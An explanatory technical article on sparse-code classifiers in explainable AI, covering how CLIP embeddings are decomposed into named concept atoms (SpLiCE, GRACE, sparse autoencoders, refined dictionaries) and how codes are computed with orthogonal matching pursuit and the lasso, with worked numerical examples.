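# Sparse-code classifiers: predictions explained by a few interpretable atoms

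## What a sparse-code classifier does

A sparse-code classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to a class. It rewrites the input as a weighted sum of a few vectors, each of which stands for something a person can name, such as "stripes" or "a fence", and computes a score for every class using only those weights. Developers present the short list of named things as the explanation of the prediction. The method belongs to explainable AI, the field that studies why models give the answers they do.

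*Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI* (Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, 2023) presents a sparse-code classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier was allowed nine ingredients per picture. For one photograph, it correctly predicted "snow leopard". The ingredients with positive amounts included "spotted or striped fur", "a mottled gray and white coat" and "a cub", along with "a cell" and "a fence", probably because the animal was in a zoo. "A striped coat" and "a white throat" had negative amounts, which Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal interpret as absence. The model then multiplied each amount by a number it had learned for the class "snow leopard". That number was large for the fur, the coat and the cub and small for the cell and the fence, so the cell and the fence were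 part of the picture's description but barely affected the score.

Such a list can also help when the answer is wrong. The same model classified an acoustic guitar as electric, and the positive ingredients were "a guitar case", "a small, handheld instrument", "music" and "equipment". None of these distinguishes the two kinds of guitar, and the model ranked "acoustic guitar" second.

### From the input to a class score

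The whole computation fits on one line:

input → embedding x → sparse code z, with x ≈ Dz → class scores Wz + b

The embedding x is a vector, a list of d numbers, that a neural network computes for the input. The vector's direction carries meaning, while its individual entries mean little to a person. Two directions are usually compared by the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If both vectors have length one, the dot product ranges from 1 when they point the same way, through 0 when they are at right angles, to −1 when they point in opposite directions.

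For images, the network is usually CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text that map to the same vector space. Training raises the dot product between the embeddings of an image and a text that belong together and lowers it for pairs that do not. This allows a text embedding to serve as an ingredient of an image embedding. For example, the phrase "striped fur" has an embedding in the same space as the photographs, so no photographs need to be labeled as striped.

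Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found that CLIP's image embeddings lie in one cone and its text embeddings in another, with similarities between the two groups close to zero. To correct for this, they subtracted the average image embedding from the image embeddings and the average concept embedding from the text embeddings before comparing them.

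The second step uses a dictionary, a matrix D whose columns are the ingredient vectors, called atoms, each of which has a name. The encoder chooses a sparse code z, with one entry per atom and nearly all entries zero, so that Dz, the weighted sum of the atoms, is close to x. The non-zero entries are the coefficients of the selected atoms, the set of selected atoms is the support, and the difference x − Dz is the residual. Finding the best code with a given number of non-zero entries is computationally intractable in general, so practical encoders approximate it, either greedily, one atom at a time, or in a single pass through a trained network.

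A coefficient in a sparse code depends on the other atoms in the sum, so it is not simply the dot product of the image with its own atom. Once "spotted or striped fur" is in the sum, a similar atom has little left to account for and will usually get a coefficient of zero. By contrast, *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that treats each concept on its own, checking whether its dot product with the image exceeds a threshold. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (Kim, Onweller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a parent of 10,000 children who asks who broke the window. The parent learns nothing if all the children raise their hands, some higher than others, but can identify the culprit if one owns up and the rest lower their hands. The analogy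 makes the method look slightly better than it is, since a sparse code may use one of two near-identical atoms for no deep reason.

All this assumes that an image embedding is roughly a sum of concept embeddings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list this as a modelling assumption in their conference slides, where they treat an image embedding as a sparse combination of text embeddings plus noise. Bhalla and colleagues tested additivity by pasting two pictures into opposite corners of a blank canvas, embedding the result, and finding the weighted sum of the two separate embeddings that matched it best. The weights averaged 0.42 to 0.48, close to the ideal even split. But the cosine between that sum and the true joint embedding was only about 0.76, which leaves about 40 per cent of the joint embedding's squared length outside the sum. The cosine for texts was higher, at 0.88. CLIP embeddings are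 therefore roughly additive, but the error is large enough to matter.

### Why more atoms than dimensions

Dictionaries for sparse coding are typically overcomplete, which means that they hold more atoms than the embedding has dimensions. A picture in the plane shows why. Take one atom that points east and one that points north. A vector pointing north-east needs both. Add a north-east atom and one is enough. More generally, d independent atoms in d dimensions give every vector exactly one code, and usually none of its entries is zero. Extra atoms create infinitely many codes for the same vector, and some of those may be short. (They also mean that the equation alone no longer settles which atoms are "in" the picture.)

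A second reason to have more atoms than dimensions concerns the networks themselves. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes the hypothesis behind much recent interpretability research, that a network's internal vectors are sums over a large set of nearly perpendicular directions, each matching a concept people can understand. In d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. If the hypothesis holds, a dictionary with only d atoms would be too small to list all the concepts the network represents.

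Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bhalla and colleagues used 15,000 atoms, the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of image captions, after some filtering. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used 4,523 for ImageNet, but only 208 for a collection of bird photographs and 128 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. CLIP embeddings have several hundred dimensions. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) discusses a version with 768. The bird and CIFAR-10 dictionaries have fewer atoms than dimensions, so they are not overcomplete, and even a code that used every atom would generally leave a residual.

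### The linear classifier

The last step is a linear classifier, the simplest kind there is. The matrix W has one row per class and one column per atom, and b holds one constant per class. The score of class c is

s_c = b_c + Σ_j W_cj z_j

where the sum runs over the atoms j. Each product W_cj z_j is the contribution of one atom to that class. Since z is zero outside the support, nine selected atoms mean nine contributions, even though W for ImageNet has about 4.5 million entries. A negative coefficient times a negative weight gives a positive contribution, which is how the missing "striped coat" can count in favour of a snow leopard. To turn the scores into probabilities, the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all classes.

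Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained only this last step. They left CLIP unchanged, computed a code for every training image, and fitted W to pairs of codes and class labels. The encoder therefore selects atoms to reproduce the embedding, without taking the classes into account, and the classifier can use only those atoms.

### Few atoms per input or few concepts per class

A model of this kind can be sparse in its features or in its weights, and the resulting explanations differ. A sparse-code classifier is sparse in its features, so each picture uses few atoms, but every class may have a weight for every atom. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared theirs with a label-free concept bottleneck model, which is sparse in its weights. A concept bottleneck model scores named concepts and then predicts from those scores alone. The label-free model takes the dot product of the image with every concept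 in its list, so almost no feature is zero, but training drives most of the classifier's weights to zero, so each class depends on a limited set of concepts.

Sparse weights explain every snow leopard picture with the same concepts, scored differently, while sparse features give each picture its own list, with "a fence" appearing when the picture contains something fence-like. Sparse features therefore make it easier to see why a particular picture got its label. They make it harder to see what the model uses to identify snow leopards in general, because the class has a weight on thousands of atoms. The workaround was to average the codes of all test images in a class. For "volcano", the top atoms then included "cone-shaped mountain", "eruption", "crater" and "Peru".

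Explanation length, the number of items a reader has to look at, is therefore the number of selected atoms in one method and the number of non-zero weights for the predicted class in the other. The acceptable length depends on the reader. Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which users coped best with fewer than 32 concepts, and recommend using between 10 and 30.

### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

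A sparse-code classifier is interpretable by design, because the quantities that explain its prediction are the ones used to compute it. These are the coefficients and the classifier weights, which anyone can multiply out to get the score. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that wasn't built to be interpretable. It describes the model from the outside, for instance by marking the pixels that seem to have mattered, and it may be wrong.

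A method that uses a sparse code can be either a classifier or a post-hoc explanation. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) classes SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, as post-hoc because its codes explain what CLIP represents in an image and do not feed a classifier. Bhalla and colleagues also propose the codes as a replacement for CLIP's embeddings, and that use would put SpLiCE among the classifiers. DictXAI, from *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), is clearly post-hoc. It codes the input x over a dictionary, feeds the reconstruction Dz into an existing model and divides the prediction among the atoms. The residual, which is the part of x missing from Dz, can make this explanation wrong, because the model may give a different answer for Dz than for x, or reach the same answer in another way. A sparse-code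 classifier never receives x, so both its prediction and its explanation leave out what the residual contained, which lowers its accuracy.

Only part of the pipeline is interpretable by design. The step from z to the class is open to inspection, and the step from x to z is an explicit optimisation problem. But x is computed from the photograph by CLIP, which is as much a black box as any other large network.

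### How the atoms got their names

Sparse coding began as a theory of vision. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) proposed that any natural image can be represented with a few descriptors from a large set. Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions (now called atoms) to reproduce small patches cut from ten photographs of the American northwest while keeping most coefficients near zero. The learned functions were small oriented edges at various scales, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. A year later, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) took up the case of more atoms than dimensions. Neither paper used sparse codes for classification.

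Wright, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation* (2009), classified faces using a dictionary made of the training photographs themselves. Their method writes a new face as a sparse sum of these photographs and picks the person whose photographs reproduce it best. Each atom had some meaning because it was a picture of a particular person. Wright, Ma and colleagues, in *Sparse representation for computer vision and pattern recognition* (2010), saw dictionaries made of or learned from training samples as the key to attaching semantic meaning to sparse codes.

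Others tuned the dictionary for accuracy instead. In *Supervised Dictionary Learning*, Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2008) learned one dictionary for all classes together with a linear function of the code for each class, the same Wz + b as above, optimizing a single objective for both good reconstruction and correct labels. In *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010) extended this supervised training to regression and other tasks. By then, sparse-code classifiers had every part except names for the atoms. An atom was whatever vector improved the training objective, so a person had to look at it and guess what it stood for. Kim and colleagues still interpreted atoms this way in 2020, with some success, on 1,000 line and bar charts. One image patch needed only 5 of their 128 atoms, and several atoms visibly matched parts of a chart.

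In 2023, Chattopadhyay and colleagues reversed the order. They started from a list of phrases and used CLIP to convert each one into a vector, so every atom had a name before the model processed any images.

The named atoms are reasons for a prediction in the arithmetical sense, because the score is the sum of their contributions and a constant. But people who read "a mottled gray and white coat" also take it to mean that the picture shows such a coat and that the model answered as it did because of the coat. Sparsity does not guarantee this. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the sparsest explanation for a picture of a cat would be the concept "cat", which is true but explains nothing. Similarly, one of the nine atoms behind a correct "great white shark" prediction in the 2023 experiments was "shark". Short lists also reduce accuracy. The ImageNet classifier was right about 63 per cent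 of the time with nine atoms per image, and about 70 per cent with around fifty, which is more than most people would want to read.

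## Where the atoms and their names come from

Every atom in a dictionary needs a vector and a name. Developers choose the names of text atoms first, and CLIP computes vectors from them. For learned atoms, an algorithm finds the vectors and someone names them later. Some methods start from named atoms and adjust their vectors to improve accuracy. In a few fields, a formula or a measurement supplies both the vector and the name.

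### Formulas and measurements

Fixed dictionaries are the simplest case. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. Its brightness at horizontal distance u and vertical distance v from the centre is

g(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu / λ)

where λ is the width of one light and one dark stripe together, and σ sets the size of the patch. Rotating and shifting the pattern gives one atom per angle and position. The name of such an atom ("vertical stripes of this width, at this spot") is bound to be right, because the formula defines it. Kolek and colleagues mention wavelets, a related family of patterns, as a typical hand-picked dictionary for images, and note that learned dictionaries can do better. For explanations there is a bigger drawback. Nine oriented edges would not tell a reader why a picture shows a snow leopard.

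Reference spectra work better as explanations. Some cameras on aircraft and satellites record the light from each patch of ground at hundreds of wavelengths. Researchers measure the spectra of known minerals, soils and plants and use them as atoms. The coefficients then have a physical meaning too. If the code for a patch is 0.6 of "grass" and 0.4 of "dry soil", about 60 per cent of the patch is grass. These spectra are probably the closest sparse coding gets to atoms that match their names. The code still goes wrong when a material is missing from the library, because the encoder represents it as a mixture of other materials, or when moisture or shade changes a spectrum.

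### Choosing the phrases

For photographs, developers embed phrases such as "a mottled gray and white coat" with CLIP's text encoder, because there is no formula for such features. One way to choose the phrases is to ask a language model which features would help to recognise each class. Chattopadhyay and colleagues took their ImageNet atoms from a list that GPT-3 had written in this way. The prompts tend to be very specific. Kolek and colleagues asked for at most five words per phrase, with no brackets and no "or", and gave the model a list of good examples ("hoofed animal", "shiny metal").

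Such lists are short and relevant, but every new task needs a new one, and an explanation can only mention concepts that the language model generated. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) add that CLIP is not guaranteed to detect the listed concepts, some of which are not visual.

The other way is to mine frequent words from captions, as Bhalla and colleagues did for SpLiCE's 15,000 atoms. They took the captions from LAION-400M, a collection of web images on which many versions of CLIP were trained, and left out the unsafe ones. Then they pruned the list until no two atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped two-word phrases whose embedding was close to the average of the two words' embeddings.

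Replacing the mined list with a dictionary written by a language model made both the reconstructions and zero-shot accuracy clearly worse on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. The zero-shot test used no trained classifier and gave each image the class whose name had the text embedding nearest to the image's reconstruction. Some of the mined list's advantage may come from its size rather than from the source of its words.

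Mined lists can be much longer. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) compared four pools of phrases: 3,498 image descriptions by ChatGPT, the 15,000 SpLiCE terms, about 153,000 entries from the dictionary database WordNet, and 1.35 million from ConceptNet, a multilingual database of general knowledge. The paper used the pools to describe directions in CLIP's internal weights, not images. ConceptNet gave the closest reconstructions at every length tested, from 5 to 50 phrases.

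A closer fit is almost to be expected with 90 times as many vectors to choose from, and it does not always help the reader. For example, one direction that seems to stand for pairs of things was described by the phrases "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". A person can work out what these have in common, but none of the phrases states it.

### Synonyms, class names and missing concepts

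When a dictionary contains synonyms, several atoms compete for the same part of the image. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) grouped the LAION vocabulary by similarity and got 120 clusters with a median of about 110 terms, even though SpLiCE's pruning had already removed the closest duplicates. One cluster contained "staring", "gazing", "observing" and "admiring". But removing synonyms also loses fine distinctions. Gentile and colleagues point out that a similarity limit of 0.9 can merge "cherry red" with "scarlet red". They also object to removing unsafe terms, because CLIP represents nudity and violence, and explanations can't include them if the dictionary has no words for them.

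Opposites such as "day" and "night" also have to stay, each as its own atom. SpLiCE allows only positive coefficients, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. Bhalla and colleagues found that antonyms are not negatives of each other in CLIP's space, so "night" could not be expressed as minus "day" even if negative coefficients were allowed.

Adding class names to the dictionary is the easiest way to raise accuracy. Many ImageNet classes are species that one or two common words cannot describe, such as the red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck. When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the SpLiCE dictionary, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose substantially. But this can produce empty explanations, such as explaining a prediction of "cat" with the atom "cat". Gentile and colleagues removed class names from their pool when studying which attributes matter for a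 classification task, because the answer would otherwise be trivial. Comparisons of accuracy between dictionaries mean little unless all of them include class names or all exclude them.

When the vocabulary lacks a concept, the encoder approximates it with other atoms. Sometimes this works well, as when SpLiCE described ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which is a fair account of a black retriever with curly fur. Other substitutes are misleading. With a vocabulary mined from ImageNet captions, Peirone and colleagues found "casio g", part of the name of a watch, among the strongest atoms for cassette players and oscilloscopes. Apparently it had come to represent digital displays in general. For rickshaws the strongest atom was "tokyo". That could reflect the photographs, CLIP's associations or a gap in the vocabulary, and a reader can't tell which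 from the atom's name.

### The modality gap

The modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings, is another weakness of text atoms, and no choice of phrases can fix it. It is harmless when labelling images but a serious problem when reconstructing them.

To see why, suppose that embeddings have four entries: the first is non-zero only for images, the second only for texts, the third stands for dogs and the fourth for cats. A photograph of a dog is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), the word "dog" is (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) and the word "cat" is (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6). The photograph has a dot product of 0.36 with "dog" and 0 with "cat", so choosing the word with the higher dot product gives the right answer. But the first entry of every word is zero, so it is also zero in every weighted sum of words. No such sum can reproduce the photograph's first entry, which accounts for 64 per cent of its squared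 length (0.8²).

SpLiCE removes this offset by mean-centring. If the image collection is half dogs and half cats, the average image is (0.8, 0, 0.3, 0.3) and the average word is (0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3). Subtracting the average image from the dog photograph and the average word from the word "dog" turns both into the same vector, (0, 0, 0.3, −0.3). With real embeddings, Bhalla and colleagues also rescale every vector to length one after the subtraction. To recover an ordinary image embedding, they add the image average to the reconstruction and rescale again. Without centring, SpLiCE did worse on all three of their measures: zero-shot accuracy, closeness of reconstruction, and overlap with human-written captions.

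After centring, the atom for "dog" represents what distinguishes "dog" from the average phrase in the vocabulary, and an image's vector represents what distinguishes that image from the average image. Bhalla and colleagues computed the average image from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, while Gentile and colleagues used a larger web collection. For a set of chest X-rays, subtracting either average would presumably leave a large component that all the X-rays share, and the codes would use atoms to represent it.

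Centring also doesn't make the two regions the same shape. SpLiCE's reconstructions kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but were far from the original vectors, often no closer than reconstructions from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly non-semantic information, such as camera angle and lighting. This is plausible, but their codes included "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", so CLIP and its vocabulary do capture some information that might be called non-semantic.

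### GRACE: preserving similarities

If text atoms cannot reproduce image vectors, one option is to preserve the similarities between images instead. GRACE, the method of Peirone and colleagues, does this by requiring images that were similar before the reconstruction to be about equally similar after it.

GRACE computes the cosine between the image embedding x and every atom, then multiplies each cosine by a number between 0 and 1 from a small neural network, which learns to turn down irrelevant atoms. A softmax converts the results e into weights:

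w = softmax(e / 0.05), x̂ = QDw

The weights are positive and add up to one. Dividing by 0.05 exaggerates differences, so an atom whose result is 0.1 higher gets about seven times the weight. The matrix Q, which is also learned, rotates (or reflects) all the atoms together towards the image region, leaving the angles between them unchanged.

Training minimises a sum of four terms. The first is the squared difference between the cosines of all pairs of original embeddings in a batch and the cosines of the corresponding pairs of reconstructions. Rotating all the reconstructions together would not change this term, so the second pushes each reconstruction to be closer to its own original than to the others. The third is a sparsity term that favours codes with few large weights. The fourth pulls together the codes of inputs from the same category and separates those from different categories.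 For ImageNet, the categories are the class labels, so GRACE, unlike SpLiCE, uses the class labels to learn its codes.

Restricting Q to a rotation made a difference on video, where Peirone and colleagues compared it with leaving the atoms in place and with applying an unrestricted linear map. They tested how often the reconstruction picked the right clip out of five for a text query, and how well similarities between codes matched people's judgments of how similar two videos are. Atoms left in place scored 75.9 per cent on the first test and a correlation of 53.9 (out of 100) on the second. The unrestricted map scored 81.3 and 48.3, and the rotation 81.4 and 51.0. The unrestricted map, which can distort the dictionary to fit the images, therefore makes the codes less like human descriptions, and a rotation avoids about half of that loss.

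The table compares GRACE with SpLiCE. "Agreement" is the share of images whose reconstructed embedding gives the same prediction as the original.

| Test | Original embedding | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy (%) | 61.9 | 42.9 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet, agreement (%) | – | 51.3 | 60.2 |
| Finding the right clip among five videos (%) | 84.9 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| Recognising actions in video (mean average precision) | 31.3 | 26.9 | 26.0 |
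| Similarity of codes against human judgment (correlation × 100) | – | 50.9 | 56.3 |
| Predicting a video's scenario from its code (mean average precision) | – | 86.1 | 73.3 |

GRACE is ahead on most of these tests. Its vocabulary doesn't explain the lead on ImageNet, since it still reached 47.4 per cent there with SpLiCE's kind of vocabulary. The class labels used in training may partly explain the lead. On a flower dataset that GRACE had not trained on, its predictions agreed with CLIP's for 42 per cent of the images, compared with 26 per cent for SpLiCE, so some of the advantage remains on unfamiliar data. But its accuracy on the flowers was 32 per cent, about half of what CLIP achieves with its original embeddings.

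The last row is closest to a sparse-code classifier. Peirone and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the codes to recognise scenarios such as cooking or sports. Accuracy was 13 points lower with GRACE's codes than with SpLiCE's, a gap they call slight, but the classifiers used only about 28 concepts instead of 633.

GRACE's codes are also only loosely sparse, because a softmax never outputs an exact zero. For video, with a vocabulary of 2,139 terms, the 50 largest weights held 73 per cent of the total, so a reader who looks at ten or twenty atoms misses a good deal of the weight.

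In the same experiments, a few hundred well-chosen words achieved most of the full dictionary's correlation with human judgment. Reducing the 2,139 terms to the 343 least redundant lowered the correlation from 56.3 to 51.4, and 79 terms gave 42.1. A list of 414 terms from GPT-5.4 reached 52.3.

### Learning the atoms first

The opposite approach is to let the images determine the atoms and look for names afterwards. Rao and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary and computes codes over it in one pass. For an embedding x it computes

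z = ReLU(Ex), x̂ = Dz

where E and D are learned matrices and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term measures the residual. The second is the sum of the coefficients, and penalising it drives most of them to zero. The training images need no labels.

Rao and colleagues then name each column of D after whichever of the 20,000 most frequent English words has the CLIP embedding with the highest cosine to it. The modality gap lowers these cosines but has little effect on the names, which depend only on the cosines' order. With the dictionary frozen, they train a linear classifier on the codes for each dataset, penalizing its weights so that they are sparse like the codes. In one example, the atoms "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" led to the prediction "ball pit".

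Every atom comes from CLIP's own embeddings, which avoids the complaint that a list of concepts may include some that CLIP cannot detect. One of the best atoms, named "asleep", responded to sleeping animals of many species across four datasets.

Every atom has a nearest word in the vocabulary, but that word may fit poorly. To see how much this matters, Rao and colleagues sorted the atoms by how well their names fitted, took some from the top, middle and bottom, and showed people the images that activated each one most. They asked whether the images had something in common and, if so, whether the name described it. The atoms were more consistent than CLIP's original neurons, but consistency fell as the fit with the name got worse. A poor fit may therefore mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word, or that there is no concept to name. A larger vocabulary helps only if the right word is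 missing.

Another, subtler weakness is that the atom's name comes from D, while E determines when the atom is active, and only the training objective links D and E.

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP model from scratch with a ReLU on its output and 72 times as many output dimensions (55,296). Each dimension is a feature that can respond to both images and texts, so they named it by finding which of 98,619 words activated it most. This would not work well with the sparse autoencoders that others had trained on ordinary CLIP, because most of their features, Qin and colleagues report, responded to only images or only texts.

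Average zero-shot accuracy over six benchmarks was 75.6 per cent, against 75.1 for an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data, though on ImageNet alone it was slightly lower, 77.1 against 78.0. Sparsity therefore need not reduce accuracy, although the larger output layer may have helped. However, an ImageNet picture activated about 470 features on average, far more than anyone would read. Names can also go out of date during training. One feature responded first to "goatee", then to "Ryan Gosling" and finally to "David Beckham".

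### Adjusting the atoms for the task

Atoms from CLIP's text encoder or a sparse autoencoder are not tuned to the classes the classifier has to tell apart. Moving them to reduce classification errors helps, but an atom that moves too far no longer matches its name. Two methods limit this mismatch in different ways.

Kolek and colleagues let the atoms move freely but replace each one with its nearest neighbour in a pool of about 300,000 phrases. They developed this for Information Pursuit, a method that classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no questions, each chosen because its answer should reveal the most about the class. Here an atom is a question, such as whether the picture contains wings. Replacing an atom with the nearest phrase has no useful gradient, so during training they pass the gradient through as if there were no replacement. They also alternate between four updates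 of the networks that choose questions and classify images and one update of the atoms, because changing an atom changes the meaning of a question the networks have already learned to use. On CIFAR-10, alternating gave 95.1 per cent accuracy with ten questions, compared with 87.0 per cent when they updated everything at once, though on some other datasets it made almost no difference.

The learned questions beat those from a language model on all six datasets. Switching to real phrases lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on bird species, but did not lower it on car models. Restricting the answers to yes or no lowered accuracy by 7 points on both CIFAR-100 and bird species.

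Every atom ends up as the exact embedding of some phrase, which gives it a name, but a phrase that nobody would think of using hardly explains anything. During training, "reins" became "zebra stripes shining", and "wide mouth" became "freight maul". Kolek and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that the gain in accuracy does not reduce interpretability.

Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, keep the original names and restrict how far the atoms can move. They choose a change Δd_j for each atom to solve

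minimise the classification loss, subject to ‖Δd_j‖ ≤ ρ for every atom j

After each training step, any atom that has gone beyond the limit set by ρ is moved back to that limit. With ρ = 0 the dictionary doesn't change, and a large enough ρ would allow any dictionary.

They also prove that small errors in the atoms can hurt prediction. Suppose every input is an exact sum of k perpendicular atoms, with coefficients of size at least γ. Shifting each atom by at most a small distance ε can then raise the squared prediction error by at least 0.4(k − 1)ε²γ². In the same idealised setting, with enough training data, their algorithm recovers the true atoms, so accuracy and interpretability improve together. This second result requires perpendicular atoms, so it does not cover an overcomplete ImageNet dictionary, whose "true" vectors are also unknown.

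For real images, Liang and colleagues set the limit ρ to 0.1. Since the atoms have length one, each can turn by less than 6 degrees and keeps a cosine of at least 0.995 with its starting point. SpLiCE's pruning treats two words as different concepts once their cosine is below 0.9, an angle of more than about 26 degrees. By that standard the names should still apply. But CLIP's text embeddings lie close together, so the method first spreads them apart and measures the limit of 0.1 from these new positions, not from the original phrase embeddings.

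With this limit, the refined atoms gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the scene collection Places365 than the same atoms left fixed, the classifier of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, or the label-free concept bottleneck model. On bird species, the bottleneck model was more accurate, partly because its image network had been trained specifically on birds. The ImageNet model used about 49 atoms per image and took about 2 hours to train, compared with 33 hours for the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues with explanations of similar length. Most of the time saved comes from a cruder encoder, which keeps every atom whose dot product with the image is large enough.

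The average atom moved by 0.041 on Places365 and 0.056 on CIFAR-10, well inside the limit. On ImageNet the average was 0.097, so nearly all the atoms must have been at or close to the limit. Without it, they would probably have moved further from their names.

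## Computing the sparse code

Once the dictionary is in place, the encoder has to choose which atoms to use for an embedding x, and how much of each. In its purest form, the task is to

minimise ‖z‖₀ subject to x = Dz

where ‖z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of z. Real embeddings are almost never exact sums of a few atoms. Developers therefore either set a maximum number of atoms k and make the residual as short as possible, or set a maximum length for the residual and use as few atoms as possible.

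Once the right atoms are chosen, least squares, the method used to fit a line to a cloud of points, easily finds the coefficients that give the shortest residual. The hard part is choosing the atoms. The ImageNet dictionary of Chattopadhyay and colleagues has 4,523 atoms, which can form about 2 × 10²⁷ sets of nine. The problem is NP-hard, so few computer scientists expect a method that solves every case quickly.

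### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which dates from 1993, builds the support one atom at a time and never removes an atom. All atoms have length one. The support starts empty, and the residual r starts as x.

1. Compute the dot product of r with every atom, and add the atom with the largest absolute value to the support.
2. Refit the coefficients of all the atoms in the support by least squares, so that Dz is as close to x as these atoms allow.
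3. Update the residual: r = x − Dz.
4. Stop if the support has k atoms or the residual is short enough. Otherwise go back to step 1.

For nine atoms and the ImageNet dictionary, this takes about 40,000 dot products and nine small least-squares problems.

A dictionary with four atoms in three dimensions is small enough to work through by hand:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0), "stripes"
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0), "animal"
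- d₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), "striped animal"
- d₄ = (0, 0, 1), "water"

Let the picture be x = (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). Its dot products with the four atoms are 0.8, 0.5, 0.88 and 0.1, so OMP starts with "striped animal". The best coefficient for a single atom of length one is its dot product with x, here 0.88. That leaves the residual

x − 0.88 d₃ = (0.272, −0.204, 0.1)

The dot products with the residual are 0.272 for "stripes", −0.204 for "animal", 0 for "striped animal" and 0.1 for "water". "Animal" is negative because 0.88 of "striped animal" already contains more animal than the picture does. OMP adds "stripes" and refits both coefficients. The first two entries of x give the equations z₁ + 0.6z₃ = 0.8 and 0.8z₃ = 0.5, so "striped animal" drops to 0.625 and "stripes" gets 0.425. The new residual is (0, 0, 0.1), with length 0.1. With a limit of two atoms, OMP stops here. A third step would add "water"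 and reproduce x exactly. Other pairs of atoms would have fitted x just as well as this one.

Plain matching pursuit is the same algorithm without the refit. It would keep the coefficient of "striped animal" at 0.88, add "stripes" with coefficient 0.272, and leave a residual of length 0.227, more than twice as long as with the refit. It would next add "animal" with coefficient −0.204, and a negative coefficient for "animal" is odd in an explanation of a picture of a striped animal.

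Refitting corrects the coefficients but can't replace a badly chosen atom. Suppose the dictionary contains only "stripes", "animal" and a third atom, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), for "striped animal by water". The picture is (1, 1, 0), one part stripes and one part animal. Its dot product is 1 with "stripes" and with "animal" but 1.33 with the third atom, so OMP picks the third atom first. With a limit of two atoms, the explanation includes water although the picture has none, and the residual has length 0.45. A third step would add the missing atom, and the refit would then set the coefficient of "striped animal by water" to zero.

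Such mistakes happen because atoms overlap. If all atoms are perpendicular, subtracting one of them from x doesn't change the dot products with the others. In that case, as Liang and colleagues show, the right atoms are simply those with the k largest dot products, and one look at x is enough. An overcomplete dictionary cannot be perpendicular, but it may come close. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, cites the standard condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements:

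(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every z with at most k non-zero entries

A small δ means that the atoms in any small set are nearly perpendicular to each other. The sparsest code is then unique, and efficient algorithms can find it. Checking whether a given dictionary meets this condition is also NP-hard. The four-atom dictionary fails for k = 3, because 0.6 "stripes" plus 0.8 "animal" minus "striped animal" is zero. Dictionaries of English phrases probably contain many combinations that nearly cancel in the same way.

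### The lasso and SpLiCE's objective

The lasso avoids the search by replacing the number of atoms with the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, written ‖z‖₁. This makes the problem convex, so a solver that keeps going downhill ends at the best solution to this easier problem, whereas OMP approximates the solution to the original one.

SpLiCE uses a lasso. Bhalla and colleagues first state the goal as the smallest number of atoms, with non-negative coefficients, for which the cosine between x and Dz is at least 1 − ε. They then replace the count with ‖z‖₁ and the cosine with a squared distance:

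minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁ subject to z ≥ 0

Here x is the centred embedding, and λ sets the penalty for using atoms. Raising one coefficient from zero by a tiny amount t reduces the squared error by about 2t⟨d, r⟩, where ⟨d, r⟩ is the dot product of the atom d with the residual r, and increases the penalty by 2tλ. The atom is worth adding only if this dot product is greater than λ, which is why most coefficients come out as exactly zero.

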